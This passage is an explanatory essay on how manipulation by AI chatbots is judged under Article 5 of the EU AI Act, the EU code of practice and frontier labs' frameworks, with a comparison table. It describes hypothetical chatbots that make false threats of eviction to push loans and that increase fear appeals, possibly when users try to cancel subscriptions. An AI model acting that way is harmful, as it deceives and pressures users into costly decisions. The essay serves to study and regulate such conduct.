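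The technique must also have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group of persons". Under the Act, this means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. To find out what customers would otherwise have done, researchers need a comparison. If 30 percent of customers borrow after the threats and 20 percent borrow after an accurate account of the rules, the threats produced about 10 extra loans per 100 customers.

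An accurate warning can change decisions too, so those 10 loans don't prove that anyone's judgement was impaired. Researchers could also ask both groups what would happen if they didn't borrow. If the threatened customers gave more wrong answers, that would be evidence that they had based their decisions on false information. The Act refers to the objective as well as the effect, so the lender's internal plans may also matter, and reading them doesn't require an experiment.

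Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. A customer who takes out an expensive loan to avoid an imaginary eviction could be paying for it for years. Loan records and complaints would be better evidence of this harm than the chatbot's wording. Harm needs separate proof because a chatbot can change people's choices without significantly harming them. In a test by Salvi and colleagues, instructing shopping assistants to persuade changed what a third of customers chose, but they were choosing a free novel, and receiving a different one is not a significant harm.

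Experiments can't easily supply the missing evidence. Akbulut and colleagues point out that inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical, so their study measured outcomes short of "significant harm". They regard these outcomes as a possible warning sign, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. A regulator would still need some way to infer the risk of serious losses in people's lives from a lost bonus in an experiment.

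The same researchers distinguish between "process harm", which is the subversion of a person's ability to reason, and "outcome harm", which depends on what the person then believes or does. Article 5 mainly addresses outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should test for both, because before release developers can observe a model's behaviour much more reliably than its consequences. Their results gave little support for their hope that manipulative cues might predict the consequences well enough to serve as an early test.

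### The EU's code of practice

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. It treats manipulation as a risk to manage in advance, whereas Article 5 bans particular practices. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, and describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. The code focuses on persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions.

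A developer can assess such a risk without identifying a victim. How often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether it will help with an influence campaign are both relevant. But the developer also has to judge how likely the techniques are to work and on how many people, which requires evidence of effects and exposure.

The code has brought persuasion back into OpenAI's policies. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit European and Californian rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI divides each of the other three risks into tiers of severity, but it has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It believes that monitoring after release may address manipulation risks better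 than testing beforehand.

That is reasonable for covert influence operations, because a test before release can't reveal who will misuse a model. But monitoring shows how people use the model, not whether anyone believes the text it produces. It also won't catch a model that manipulates its own users unless the company looks for that too.

### A chatbot that uses more fear appeals

Suppose a company updates its chatbot and finds that the share of replies that appeal to fear has risen from 4 to 8 percent. It used the same prompts and the same judge for both versions, so the difference is real. Nobody has checked what the appeals were about or how users responded.

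| Test or rule | What the company could conclude | What it would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Nothing, because persuasion isn't a tracked category | Whether the update affects a category that is tracked |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The new version may deserve closer monitoring | Whether anyone is using it for a manipulative campaign |
| Google's manipulation threshold | The new version may deserve a test on people | Whether it substantially changes beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm as a likely result |
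| Anthropic's simulated campaign | Nothing about whether the model could run one | How the model performs on the mock platform |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | Nothing, unless the new appeals are attempts to persuade on harmful topics | Whether the old version would have refused or stayed neutral |
| Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act | There may be some evidence of a manipulative technique | Whether the appeals are manipulative, distort decisions and are likely to cause significant harm |
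| EU code of practice | The model's behaviour has changed in a way that may affect its risk assessment | How well the appeals work, and on how many people |

Even the entry for Article 5 is generous, because an appeal to fear can also be good advice, as in "Chest pain can mean a heart attack, so call an ambulance now." If the old version gave too little warning about medical emergencies, the doubling might be an improvement. The Attempt to Persuade Eval could also miss a change for the worse. If both versions always try to recruit users to a violent group, but the new one does it in a more frightening way, the rate of attempts stays at 100 percent.

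The company could learn more by reading a sample of the new appeals and checking whether they are true. It could then randomly assign users to the old or the new version and compare what the two groups decide and how well they understand their options. Even if the decisions were the same, Akbulut and colleagues would object to appeals that try to bypass people's reasoning. The company should also check when the new appeals occur. If most appear when users try to cancel a subscription, it should look at what it has been training the chatbot to do.
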